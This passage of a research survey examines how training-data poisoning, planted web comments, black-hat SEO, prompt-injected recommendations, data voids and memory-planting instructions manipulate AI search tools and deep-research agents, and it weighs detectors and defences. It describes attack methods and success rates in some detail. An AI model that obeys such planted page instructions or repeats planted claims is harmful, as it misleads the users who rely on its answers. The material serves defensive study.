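| A claim that one company is better than another | Rewriting (Graf and colleagues) | Survived in 65.3% of documents |
| Ordinary questions and answers | Best of four detectors (Furukawa and Oprea) | Found 38.8% |
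| Short answers with a hidden preference | Language model judge with a full description of the attack (Draganov and colleagues) | Found 1.4% to 5.8% |

These checks mostly detect abnormal text, so they easily catch crude poison. A quality classifier rejects garbled words whatever their purpose, and a rewriting model removes random characters because they carry no meaning.

A false claim in good English, such as the one about the limescale powder's certificate, has no such differences. A rewriting model may well keep it, because its task is to preserve the text's meaning.

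The hidden-preference poison contains no false claim to check. Each answer is acceptable by itself, and the preference seems to come from slight patterns across thousands of them. Checks that compared the whole dataset with a clean one also missed it, flagging poisoned answers about as often as clean ones.

This attack would be hard to carry out through web spam. Draganov and colleagues usually poisoned the entire fine-tuning set, and they found that success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, whereas in the backdoor studies it depended on the number. A company that supplies the examples could control most of a fine-tuning set, but someone posting on websites can't.

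Detection is also harder in pretraining corpora because poison is so rare in them. In the crowdsourcing test, about one example in fifty was poisoned, and the best detector wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the benign ones. If 250 of the 9.7 billion documents left in Dolma 3 after deduplication were poisoned, and the detector did equally well there, it would find about 97 of them and also flag around 125 million legitimate documents. A stricter cutoff would reduce the false positives but catch even less of the poison.

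### Proposed defences

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline. They did not test any of them.

1. Comment-aware extraction would separate comments from the main text, then remove them or filter them by their own standards. A planted comment could no longer benefit from a good article above it.
2. Provenance-based filtering would flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight.
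3. Comparison of page snapshots would look for user-submitted text that appeared between two crawls and treat those pages as riskier.

Planted comments get through because the filters score whole pages, so comment-aware extraction seems the most promising defence. The program would have to recognise comment sections across many site designs, but Graf and colleagues already did something similar to find comments for their study. Provenance-based filtering is cruder, since it penalises a page for having an open comment form whether or not anyone has abused it.

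Snapshot comparison could use the copies that Common Crawl already keeps. Since pages routinely gain new comments, it would need some further sign of manipulation, such as similar comments appearing on many unrelated sites at once. Snapshot comparison would also correct a weakness in Dolma 3, which keeps the most recent of several near-copies. If someone adds a comment to an old page, the corpus is likely to keep the version with the comment.

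None of the three would affect the limescale site's own article, because its owner wrote the false claim into the main text. Excluding the whole site in time would work in that case, but excluding sites is poorly suited to planted comments, which may be spread over thousands of sites whose owners did nothing wrong.

Website operators could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating comments. WordPress, a system for running websites, was used on 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted, so a change to its default settings could affect a large part of the web.

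The defences with test results are those already described: quality classifiers, anomaly detectors, language model judges and rewriting. The result for rewriting is incomplete, because Graf and colleagues checked whether planted claims survived it but did not train a model on the rewritten text to see whether the preference survived too.

Draganov and colleagues also questioned the poisoned models directly after training. A judge flagged a problem in every case, compared with 30% for a clean model. This worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Direct questioning may therefore be better at finding a constant commercial preference than a backdoor, but the developer still has to ask about the right product.

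### Larger models and real websites

In their EU summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 respectively. That is at least 38 times as much as the largest model in the backdoor study was trained on. In that study, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold, which is a reason to expect the pattern to continue at larger scales. This is an extrapolation, however, and it covers only a simple behaviour set off by a trigger.

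The effect of model size varies across the studies. Bouaziz and colleagues found larger models more sensitive to their poison, and Draganov and colleagues saw a similar trend. In the study of planted preferences, larger models also learned more from the lowest dose, but fine-tuning removed more of what they had learned. Larger models may be quicker to learn from poison and easier to correct. The largest model in that study had 1.3 billion parameters and had only fairly brief fine-tuning, so its remaining 2.6 points are a poor guide to a commercial model trained for much longer.

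For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues simulated the injection and posted real comments only on test sites they had set up themselves. They can estimate what happens once a comment is on a page, but not how many comments real sites would delete first.

The 5.5% survival rate comes from one open pipeline. If a commercial developer removes comments during extraction, planted comments have almost no chance of reaching its corpus. If it filters less strictly than Dolma 3, the chance could be higher than 0.13%. A developer could measure the chance for its own pipeline by adding harmless marked comments to stored pages and counting how many reach the final corpus.

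## Experiments with spam and prompt injection in retrieved pages

Researchers test retrieval by giving an existing system spam or planted text and reading its answers. Unlike the poisoning experiments, these tests don't require training a model.

### Old spam techniques against AI search engines

Black-hat search engine optimization means raising a site's ranking by methods that search engines ban. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested how well it works on AI search engines. They ran 11,800 search terms on Google, looked for sites that had reached the top 50 results by cheating, and selected 200 for each of five techniques:

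- Semantic confusion mixes illicit adverts into copied, legitimate text.
- Redirection exploits a weakness in a reputable site to send its visitors elsewhere.
- Cloaking shows a search engine's crawler a different page from the one people see.
- Keyword stuffing fills a page with popular search terms.
- Link farms are networks of poor sites that link to each other.

The researchers then gave each search term to nine AI search products, three times per product, and checked whether the answer cited the spam site. Four products were commercial (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Komo) and five were open-source. Overall, 99.78% of the attacks failed. Multiplying the study's average rates for each stage gives this breakdown:

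| Where the attack ended | Out of 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|
| The product ran no search | 157 |
| The search results did not include the site | 828 |
| The results included the site, but the answer did not cite it | 13 |
| The answer cited the site | 2 |

Most of the sites that were stopped were stopped at the search stage, but spam filters may explain little of this. Chen and colleagues counted a site as stopped whenever it failed to appear, whatever the reason. They had picked sites that ranked on Google for one exact search term, and most AI products rewrite a question before searching. When the researchers put the rewritten queries into Google, about 98% failed to bring up the original site, so the change of wording was enough to lose nearly all of them. Legitimate pages may also drop out when the wording changes, but the study gives no comparable figure for them.

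The 157 attacks that ended before any search are also weak evidence of a defence. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the terms. It refused about 30% of these on safety grounds and misread the rest as statements that did not call for a search.

The model's choice of which results to cite stopped only 13 attacks in 1,000, partly because so few sites reached that stage. The researchers also found that the share of illegal links fell by about 75% on average between the search results and the answer's list of sources. Models have been trained to avoid illegal goods, but the limescale powder is legal, so this training would not lead them to leave it out.

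Komo did worst, citing about 1.6% of the spam sites overall and about 4.5% of those that used semantic confusion. Some of the latter may not have been spam, since the researchers found 23 mistakes when they checked 100 pages that their software had assigned to this category.

Chen and colleagues also built 450 test sites to compare techniques designed for AI search. On several products, the best techniques accounted for at least twice as many successes as unaltered pages. The paper reports each technique's share of the successes but not its success rate, so the results rank the techniques but don't show how dangerous any of them is. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the test sites.

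The researchers reported to Google all 1,602 examples of black-hat spam they had found. Those sites would make a good test of whether sites flagged in search are also excluded from training data, but outsiders could check only whether they were flagged in search.

### Page text that changes a recommendation

Spam sites usually have to appear in search results before a model reads them. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) studied only how a page can influence a model that is already reading it. In one of the first demonstrations on live products, they created pages for fictional cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. Copilot recommended a fictional camera 34.0% of the time. After the researchers added text meant to manipulate the model, the rate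 rose to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

In their questions, the researchers told Copilot to look at their own website, which an ordinary shopper wouldn't do, so the experiment doesn't show how often shoppers would come across such a page. Microsoft also changed Bing after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, so the rates may no longer apply.

Explicit instructions worked best in search, but when a model had to choose among plugins (outside programs it can use), highly exaggerated claims about a plugin were enough to sway it. An injection detector could miss such claims.

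An instruction on one page could also promote another page. On Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% when a page promoted itself. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer never mentioned the page that contained the instruction. A developer who looked only at the answer to decide which manipulative sites to exclude might therefore flag the promoted site instead of the one that contained the instruction.

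### When every seller does it

Suppose four companies sell descaling powder. If one plants text that sways an assistant, it takes recommendations from the other three, which then have a reason to do the same. Once all four have done it, none has an advantage, and the assistant's advice is worse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller does better by manipulating the assistant, but all of them would do better if nobody did.

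Nestaas and colleagues tested this with four competing pages on Bing and Perplexity. Sellers as a group lost recommendations as more of them manipulated the model. Claude 3 Opus, the model they used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when faced with several attacks at once. The researchers write that a seller gains by manipulating the model no matter how many others already do. However, their chart appears to show that this incentive disappears once three sellers have joined in, because the fourth loses 16 percentage points on Bing and 99 on Perplexity by doing the same.

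Newer experiments have tested generative engine optimisation (GEO), which need not involve hidden instructions. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), the first brand to optimise its description gained 0.802 on the study's measure of payoff, but each brand gained only 0.007 when all of them did so. Fictional brands that had not optimised their descriptions received no recommendations across 1,414 trials.

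The established brand recovered most of its lead once everyone had optimised. Its recommendation rate was then 99.4% with Claude, 96.2% with GPT and 84.9% with Gemini. A small seller might therefore have to optimise to be considered at all, and still lose to the established brand.

*C-SEO Bench* (2025), by contrast, found that most of these techniques were largely ineffective and that moving a page higher in the list of sources a model reads helped significantly more. The two studies disagree about how much the first seller to use the techniques gains, perhaps partly because they measured different outcomes. Both found that the gains shrink as more sellers adopt the techniques.

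A search company could try to change sellers' incentives instead of filtering harder. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) simulated a platform that gives credit for facts a source supports and penalises suspected manipulation. The simulated sellers responded with more substantial pages, and the answers improved more than under conventional defences. The simulation had one platform and one group of sellers. A real platform would also have to check the supporting sources.

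### Planted comments and deep-research agents

A spammer whose own site ranks poorly or has been flagged can instead post on a page that AI systems already read. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov at Cornell Tech tested this on three open-source deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. A deep-research agent breaks a question into many searches, reads the results and writes a long report with sources. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and searched through Google.

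They began by measuring which pages the agents retrieve, using 176 questions on 11 topics such as antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved addresses were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The same pages kept returning. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that appeared for two or more questions. In the most extreme case, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions on a product comparison. (The agents read the text on such pages, not the video.)

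Someone who wants to influence a topic therefore doesn't have to predict a user's exact question. But a page that recurs in one set of runs may not recur in the next. In the later attack runs, the paper lists no OmniThink session that retrieved the targeted page for the product comparison.

For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that had come up most often. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and, if that page was among them, added to its extract about 13 words recommending a fictional product or service. They didn't post anything on the page itself. The extract of each page in search results is typically about 25 words, so the planted text made up roughly a third of the altered extract.

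| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Of those, reports that named the fictional product | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| All sessions, reports that named the fictional product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the two above it, so for STORM it is 0.762 × 0.486, or about 0.37. The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% covers only sessions that retrieved the page, so the last row is closer to the rate a user asking one of these questions would face.

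Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the rate among affected sessions to between 42% and 62%. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. These words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, but the agents named the product in 30% to 53% of affected sessions. None of the three agents filtered the text within a page, so they received even the comments at the bottom of a thread.

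Using the short extracts, STORM named a fictional roadside assistance company in every affected session but never named a fictional cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be more sceptical of an unknown currency.

Chen and colleagues had also tested STORM, and black-hat spam sites almost never appeared in its search results. The two findings are compatible because the spam sites had to rank on their own, whereas the planted recommendation was on a page that already ranked well.

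After a draft of the Cornell paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that similar manipulation was already happening there and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, most of which lack official approval in the United States. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 questions and named a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. This rate is lower than for the other topics, but people could ingest what these reports recommend.

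### Three defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues first tried blocking eight sites that host user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. They ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM with and without the block. The block keeps out any text planted on those sites, but not text planted on other forums.

Co-STORM didn't search for replacement sources, so it used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. Another model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell by only about 1%, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

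The researchers nevertheless say in the paper's abstract that this defence degrades the reports. They argue that their grades mainly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since someone who has cancelled a subscription may know things that the company's help page leaves out. But their results don't show a serious loss, and they tested only one agent.

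Another option is to have a language model screen each source before the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls this would require but did not test how well it works. Checking only user-generated pages would increase calls by 7% to 11%, while checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. The effect on answer quality is unknown and would depend mostly on how often the screening model rejected honest comments that praise a product.

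The researchers tested a form of screening that needs less computation, which measures how predictable a text is. Earlier attacks on retrieval systems often used garbled text, which a filter could catch by its odd wording. The researchers compared 300 extracts containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones and found the planted text slightly more fluent. A filter that rejected odd wording would therefore have removed real users' comments and kept the spam. The best of the three measures of predictability scored only 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

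The last defence checks the finished report. Zhang and colleagues used software that scores similarity of meaning to compare each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. The scores averaged between 0.86 and 0.89. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored lower, at 0.72 to 0.80, so the manipulated reports didn't stand out.

This comparison is less informative than it looks, because two reports on the same question ought to resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have made a better baseline. A working product also wouldn't have a clean report to compare with. The test does show that adding one recommendation barely changes a report, so a check of overall similarity is unlikely to find it. Looking up each recommended product in a second source might work better, but the researchers did not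 try that. They also didn't measure whether the similarity check reduced answer quality, since it never removed anything.

### Independent tests of injection detectors

The planted recommendations at Cornell contained no commands, so a prompt-injection detector would have had little to find. For pages that do contain commands, the important figures are a detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless texts it flags). Both are needed because a detector can get a perfect score on either one alone by flagging every text or none.

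*PromptSleuth* (2025) compared eight existing defences, including detectors and special ways of wording the trusted prompt. The one with the best balance caught 65% of attacks and flagged 12% of harmless texts. Another raised no false alarms but missed every attack. The paper also proposes a competing method, so its researchers had some incentive to choose a test on which the existing defences would do badly.

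A 12% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for an agent that reads many pages. If the agent reads 12 harmless pages for a question and the errors are independent, the detector will wrongly flag at least one of them 78% of the time. Using such a detector to exclude whole sites would be worse, because an honest site with 20 pages would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors in *PIDS-Bench*, including on harmless text that resembles an attack and on text from unfamiliar sources. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of no more than 10%, but the fine-tuned detectors far exceeded this on harmless text from outside sources, and more training examples didn't solve the problem. A detector trained on one collection of texts may partly be recognising that collection's style, which is little help on the open web.

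Detectors also seem to be weaker against indirect injections, the kind of attack that matters most in retrieval. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which evaluates detectors from Meta and the security company ProtectAI, cites other research in which several detectors already in use failed on such injections. The same research found that standard ways of splitting test data overstate how well detectors perform on a new dataset.

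Developers' own tests can overstate a detector's performance even more. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes detectors that scored perfectly on a test of indirect injection, but acknowledges that the people who built the test knew what the detectors measured. Adding one of the new detectors raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless prompts from an outside collection.

All these rates may also be too optimistic in practice. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) shows that a detector which seems effective against known attacks can do much worse when attackers adapt to it.

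### From open-source agents to commercial products

In a simulation, researchers can run the same question with and without the planted text and record every step. The Cornell results are therefore good evidence that the planted words caused the recommendations. No report named the fictional product in sessions that didn't retrieve an altered page. The researchers also avoided the risk of misleading real users by not posting the text online.

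The experiments left out what happens before retrieval. A real comment has to survive moderation, and a search engine has to index it. For the 13-word attack, the search engine would also have to include those words in its short extract of the page, whereas the researchers' software put them there every time. This probably makes the headline rates too high for a single comment on a busy thread. But in the test with whole threads, the planted text was always at the end, where some agents are least likely to read it, so a popular comment nearer the top might do better.

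The results also may not hold for newer models, because the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. A newer one might discount a product that only one comment mentions, or it might rely on the comment just as much, since nothing in the text looks like an attack. Chen and colleagues tested commercial products, but they used GPT-4o-mini for ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5 for Google's product, so their results are also dated.

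Commercial products also differ in the sources they cite. Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research without planting anything. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's 5,157 citations, compared with 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). In Gemini's case, 102 of those pages recurred within a topic. Gemini therefore seems more exposed to planted comments, although the researchers could not test whether it would repeat one. OpenAI's product may avoid user-generated pages when it searches, or it may read them without citing them, in which case a planted comment could still influence a report.

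## Observations of deployed assistants and the live web

The Cornell simulation left out moderation, indexing and ranking. Several testers have included at least some of these steps by publishing false claims on the open web and asking commercial assistants about them.

### A hot-dog champion and an invented disease

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Germain says in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that this took him 20 minutes. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating his claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

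A day is far too short to train a new model, so the assistants must have found the article through retrieval. Germain said in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that his site doesn't get much traffic. His success is less surprising because his page had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the topic was a flat line. Hardly anyone was looking for hot-dog-eating journalists, so other sites had little reason to write about them.

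One joke page can't show how often such tricks work, or that Claude is harder to fool, because Claude's search may never have returned the page. The BBC also found manipulated answers on more serious subjects, including health and personal finance according to beeweststudio's *The AI at Google is being manipulated* (2026), a blog copy of the BBC's follow-up in May. Both subjects have plenty of good sources, but a narrow question about one product or clinic may have very few.

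An older hoax lasted much longer. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of an invented condition, "bixonimania", to a preprint server. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real within weeks. Articles in peer-reviewed journals then cited the fake studies. In 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that the condition was probably made up, but a few days later said it was real.

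The first answers, like those in the hot-dog test, came too quickly for training to be a likely explanation. The answers from 2026 are harder to explain because newer models could by then have learned the word in training from the fake studies, the articles that cited them or news about the hoax, and could also have retrieved any of those pages still online. Deleting the two studies would not have removed the claim from the articles that cited them. NDTV reported that chatbots began to change their answers after Thunström wrote about the experiment, which gave them a competing source.

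### The made-up concept test

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Fudan University in China. They first asked 10 AI search tools 120 questions to find out which sites each tool cites. For each tool, between six and ten of the ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The researchers then picked each tool's most-cited site on which they could post, which gave them nine sites, including YouTube, Medium and the Chinese portal Sohu.

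In April 2026 the researchers posted an article on each of three topics to every site. The topics were a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a fictional keyboard, and whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. The articles contained invented names and numbers so that the researchers could recognise them in an answer. They then asked each tool five questions per topic every day for a week.

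| Planted topic | Tools that cited a planted article | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion about programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Fictional keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages cover only the tools that cited a planted article, starting on the day each first did so. Across all tools, topics and days, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. These lower figures are closer to what a user asking one of the questions that week would have seen.

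All four tools that mainly serve the English-language web cited the fictional concept. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Grok cited a planted article in 30 of 32 answers, Google's tool in 15 of 33, Perplexity in 13 of 35 and ChatGPT in 7 of 20. Grok repeated an invented detail in 53% of its answers and Perplexity in none, so a citation doesn't necessarily mean the page changed the answer.

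A follow-up by Liu and colleagues suggests that most planted claims succeed, despite the results for the two weaker topics. They invented 10 more topics, including foods, places and products, and published three posts about each. For nine of the ten, at least one tool cited a post or repeated an invented detail, and the median topic was cited by five tools. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail.

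### How much a shortage of sources explains

A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no reliable material. When someone asks about it, a search system has few pages to choose from, and a planted page may be the best match. The programmers question was the opposite case, because the planted articles had to compete with much existing discussion.

The keyboard is harder to explain because it was as fictional as the concept, and no tool had any information about it beforehand. But the researchers asked whether it suited a particular use, how it compared with others and whether to buy it. Many pages about real keyboards bear on such questions, while only the planted articles could define the Cactus Gravity Protocol. The result probably depends on how many competing sources address the question, whether or not they name the product. Liu and colleagues do not single out a cause,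 because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 false claims, published a single page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31% used the page's content or linked to it, and the rate depended heavily on where the page was published.

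| Website that hosted the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established domain, over six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros show that a shortage of sources is not enough to get a page into an assistant's answers. The third group of pages had as little competition as the others, but search systems apparently never picked them up. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they published matched articles about little-known places. An article on a site that the tools often cited always appeared first, while even 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site drew no citation within a week. Germain also used his own website, but a working journalist's site may have years of links and be in the search index even if few people read it.

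Two features of Guerra and colleagues' test make the threat look larger. Every question included the false claim or the unusual term, as if someone had already prompted the user to look it up. An answer also counted as a success even if it warned the user about the page. However, only 27% of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page expressed any doubt about it. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones, but sceptical wording did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

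The researchers did not run the same test on well-covered subjects, so they cannot say how much the shortage of sources contributed. Their closest comparison is one page that tied a silly claim about a nail company to the heavily reported Epstein files. It succeeded in only one of nine answers (11%).

The limescale site's owner benefits from making a false claim about an obscure descaling powder, because it faces little competition. If a search engine drops his domain, he can open another, but these results suggest that a new site would struggle to be noticed at first. He would probably do better to post on an established site. He could also pay someone to do it, as Liu and colleagues did for $14. Within 28 minutes of payment, a marketing firm had put up 13 posts about a fictional research method. An hour later, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented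 terms. This was a single purchase, so it shows that such services can work, but not how often.

Deleting a planted page doesn't always remove it from answers at once. Liu and colleagues took down all 27 articles from their main test after 11 days. Four days later, when they stopped checking, Doubao was still citing deleted articles about the fictional concept. They suspect stored copies or a slow refresh of the index. An assistant might likewise keep citing a page that a search engine has just flagged.

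Data voids can also fill without deliberate deception. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), a search consultant describes asking Perplexity for industry news and reading about a Google ranking update that never happened. Perplexity's two sources were marketing agency blogs, apparently written by AI. Other sites repeated the story, giving AI search tools more pages to cite.

### The Pravda network

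The Pravda network is a group of websites that publishes Russian propaganda in bulk. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has audited leading chatbots and reported that they repeat the network's false claims. Academic researchers have found far lower rates of repetition and also disagree about the cause. According to Guerra and colleagues, a study by Alyukov and others traced the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids rather than to the volume of disinformation.

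The rates may differ partly because the questions differ. Few reliable outlets may have covered a network's own false stories, so a chatbot asked about them may find few other sources. A chatbot asked general questions about the war in Ukraine has thousands of other sources to draw on. Asking about the false stories measures how a chatbot handles its hardest cases, while asking general questions is closer to what most users would experience, so the two rates are not interchangeable.

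The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the network's influence comes from volume, it should grow on well-covered subjects too as the network publishes more. If it comes from data voids, the network's pages should appear mainly in answers about obscure claims, and less often once reliable outlets have written about those claims.

The field tests fit the second explanation better, at least for retrieval. Guerra and colleagues needed only one page per claim, as long as search systems could find it. Liu and colleagues published between 1 and 20 articles on each of six invented topics, and the topic with 20 articles received only about five times as many citations as the topic with one. This comparison is rough because the topics differed as well as the number of articles, and 20 articles are very few for a propaganda network.

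A chatbot that links to one of the network's sites has retrieved it, but the link is not evidence of what the model learned in training. Based on the poisoning experiments, a publisher that produces text in bulk might well get enough of it into a training corpus to affect a model, though deduplication and fine-tuning would probably weaken the effect.

Researchers could look for a training effect by turning web search off and asking models about the network's claims. But a model might have learned a claim from Russian state media or social networks instead. A better test would compare models with training cutoffs before and after the network first published a particular story.

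### Instructions to remember a site

The planted pages in these tests made false claims, but some people plant instructions instead. Bonifield describes one form, "recommendation poisoning", as injecting models with instructions to remember a website as an authority. Site owners have used it alongside biased "best of" lists to influence AI answers.

The word "remember" is important because some assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. If the limescale site's owner got an instruction into those notes, the assistant might favour his shop months later in a conversation about shower heads. Even if a search engine had removed his site by then, the note would remain until the developer or the user found and deleted it. The instruction would affect only that user's assistant, not the underlying model.

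Counting planted instructions is easier than measuring their effects. Most assistants will never visit most of the pages where Khodayari and colleagues found injections. An injection also need not be an attack. For example, a publisher might plant one to stop AI systems from copying its articles.

### Companies that seem to disappear from answers

In May 2026, search consultants told the BBC that Google and ChatGPT were quietly removing self-promoting companies from their answers. If the consultants are right, developers are already acting on something like a spam flag, at least in retrieval.

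The claim is plausible. Many companies publish lists of the best products or firms in their field and put themselves first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* reported that Google has warned against these lists. But neither Google nor OpenAI has published a list of dropped companies, and a company can disappear from answers for other reasons.

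AI search tools give different answers to the same question from day to day. Guerra and colleagues repeated their questions daily and accepted the results once more than 80% of outcomes matched the previous run, so almost a fifth could still differ from one day to the next. A company's name may therefore disappear from the answers by chance, even if no filter has changed.

An ordinary loss of search ranking would look the same as a separate blocklist for AI. Google's AI features rely on its search rankings, so a company whose lists fall in those rankings would probably appear in fewer AI answers too. A company's lists can also appear less often once other sites have written about its products, because an assistant no longer has to depend on the manufacturer's own list.

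If a company appears in one assistant but not in another, that doesn't prove much either. Liu and colleagues compared the 20 most-cited sites for every pair of tools and found that, on average, only about a fifth of the sites on either list were on both.

To test the consultants' claim convincingly, researchers would need to compare self-promoting companies with similar companies that don't publish such lists. They would ask each assistant the same questions many times over several weeks and record whether each company's pages still ranked in ordinary search. If only the self-promoters disappeared from AI answers while their search rankings held steady, a filter specific to AI answers would be the most likely explanation. Without such a comparison, the claim is plausible but unproven.

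### False Google results for suspected scrapers

Such a test needs a rank tracker, a program that searches Google automatically and records where sites appear. Rank trackers have become less reliable since September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* quotes Nozzle, a company that makes one, as claiming that Google has been answering some trackers' requests "with a complete page whose results are wrong".

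*Poisoned SERPs* (Kazlauskas, 2026) reports on 27.5 million pages of search results that Nozzle collected from 49 countries between 13 September and 9 October. Nozzle called a page poisoned if fewer than half of the sites that usually rank for the search were on it and the missing sites later returned. It had enough history to judge 17.8 million of the pages. About 8% were poisoned, compared with 0.17% in the weeks before, and the share peaked at about a quarter in late September. Most of the false readings lasted for a single search, and 78% recovered within three days.

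Other companies noticed problems at around the same time. In Search Engine Journal's *How Rank Trackers Say They Handle Suspect Google Results*, SEOmonitor estimates that about 8% of the results it receives each day are incomplete or incorrect, and Ahrefs puts the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the supplier. Rank trackers have therefore probably been receiving bad results, though these companies may share suppliers, so their reports may not be fully independent.

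The reason is much less certain. According to a later Search Engine Journal article, Google has said only that its technical measures are meant to curb abusive behaviour, and has not confirmed that they target rank trackers. Nozzle believes the target is AI companies that collect Google's results in bulk to feed their answers. In *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (2026), Search Engine Roundtable also suspects AI bots, along with SerpApi, a company that sells scraped results. Google is suing SerpApi, and in *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping* it accuses the company of disguising its bots to get around security measures.

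Google may also be trying to save money by giving suspicious visitors a version of its results that is cheaper to produce. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Fighting SERP Tracking. AI Agents May Make It Worse* cites a report from the network company Cloudflare that daily requests from AI agents on its network grew by more than 1,700% in a year. Some of Nozzle's data fits the cost explanation, since AI summaries appeared on 35% of the affected pages and 54% of normal ones. If cost is the motive, the wrong results might be a side effect rather than a deliberate deception.

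An AI tool that relies on scraped Google results could be receiving the same false pages. If each search independently had an 8% chance of returning a false page, an agent that ran ten searches for one question would get at least one false page 57% of the time. A false page looks normal and doesn't produce a detectable error as a blocked request does, so the agent would write its answer from the wrong sites. Nozzle measured rank trackers, not AI tools, and nobody has yet shown that these pages have affected an AI tool's answer.

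Reddit's share of top-ten appearances on the affected pages rose from 20.8% to 28.8%, and Facebook, LinkedIn and Quora also gained, according to DonanımHaber's *Google arama sonuçlarını kasıtlı olarak zehirliyor*, a Turkish news report. Anyone can post on these replacement sites, so false results could expose an AI tool to more planted comments while hiding the company websites and news articles that might contradict them.

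False results pages would also mislead a developer trying to work out Google's spam judgements. A developer without its own search engine could watch for sites that disappear from Google's results and exclude them from its next training corpus. But a false page omits most of the usual sites, even though Google has not penalised them. The developer would have to repeat each search over several days before treating a missing site as flagged, and would need far more of the automated searches that Google is trying to stop.

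## What excluding content costs, and who bears it

A developer who excluded every site missing from a false results page would lose legitimate sites along with the spam. Even an accurate detector excludes some legitimate pages, because they vastly outnumber malicious ones.

### Error rates at the scale of the web

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion pages and 0.1% of them, or 1 million, are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 900,000 malicious pages and 9.99 million legitimate ones, so the developer loses about 11 legitimate pages for every malicious page removed.

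The share of flagged pages that are malicious depends heavily on how rare malicious pages are in the corpus. If 1% of the corpus were malicious, 48% of the flagged pages would be malicious. In a test where half the pages are attacks, the figure would be 99%. A detector can therefore score very well on a balanced test and still remove mostly legitimate pages from a real corpus.

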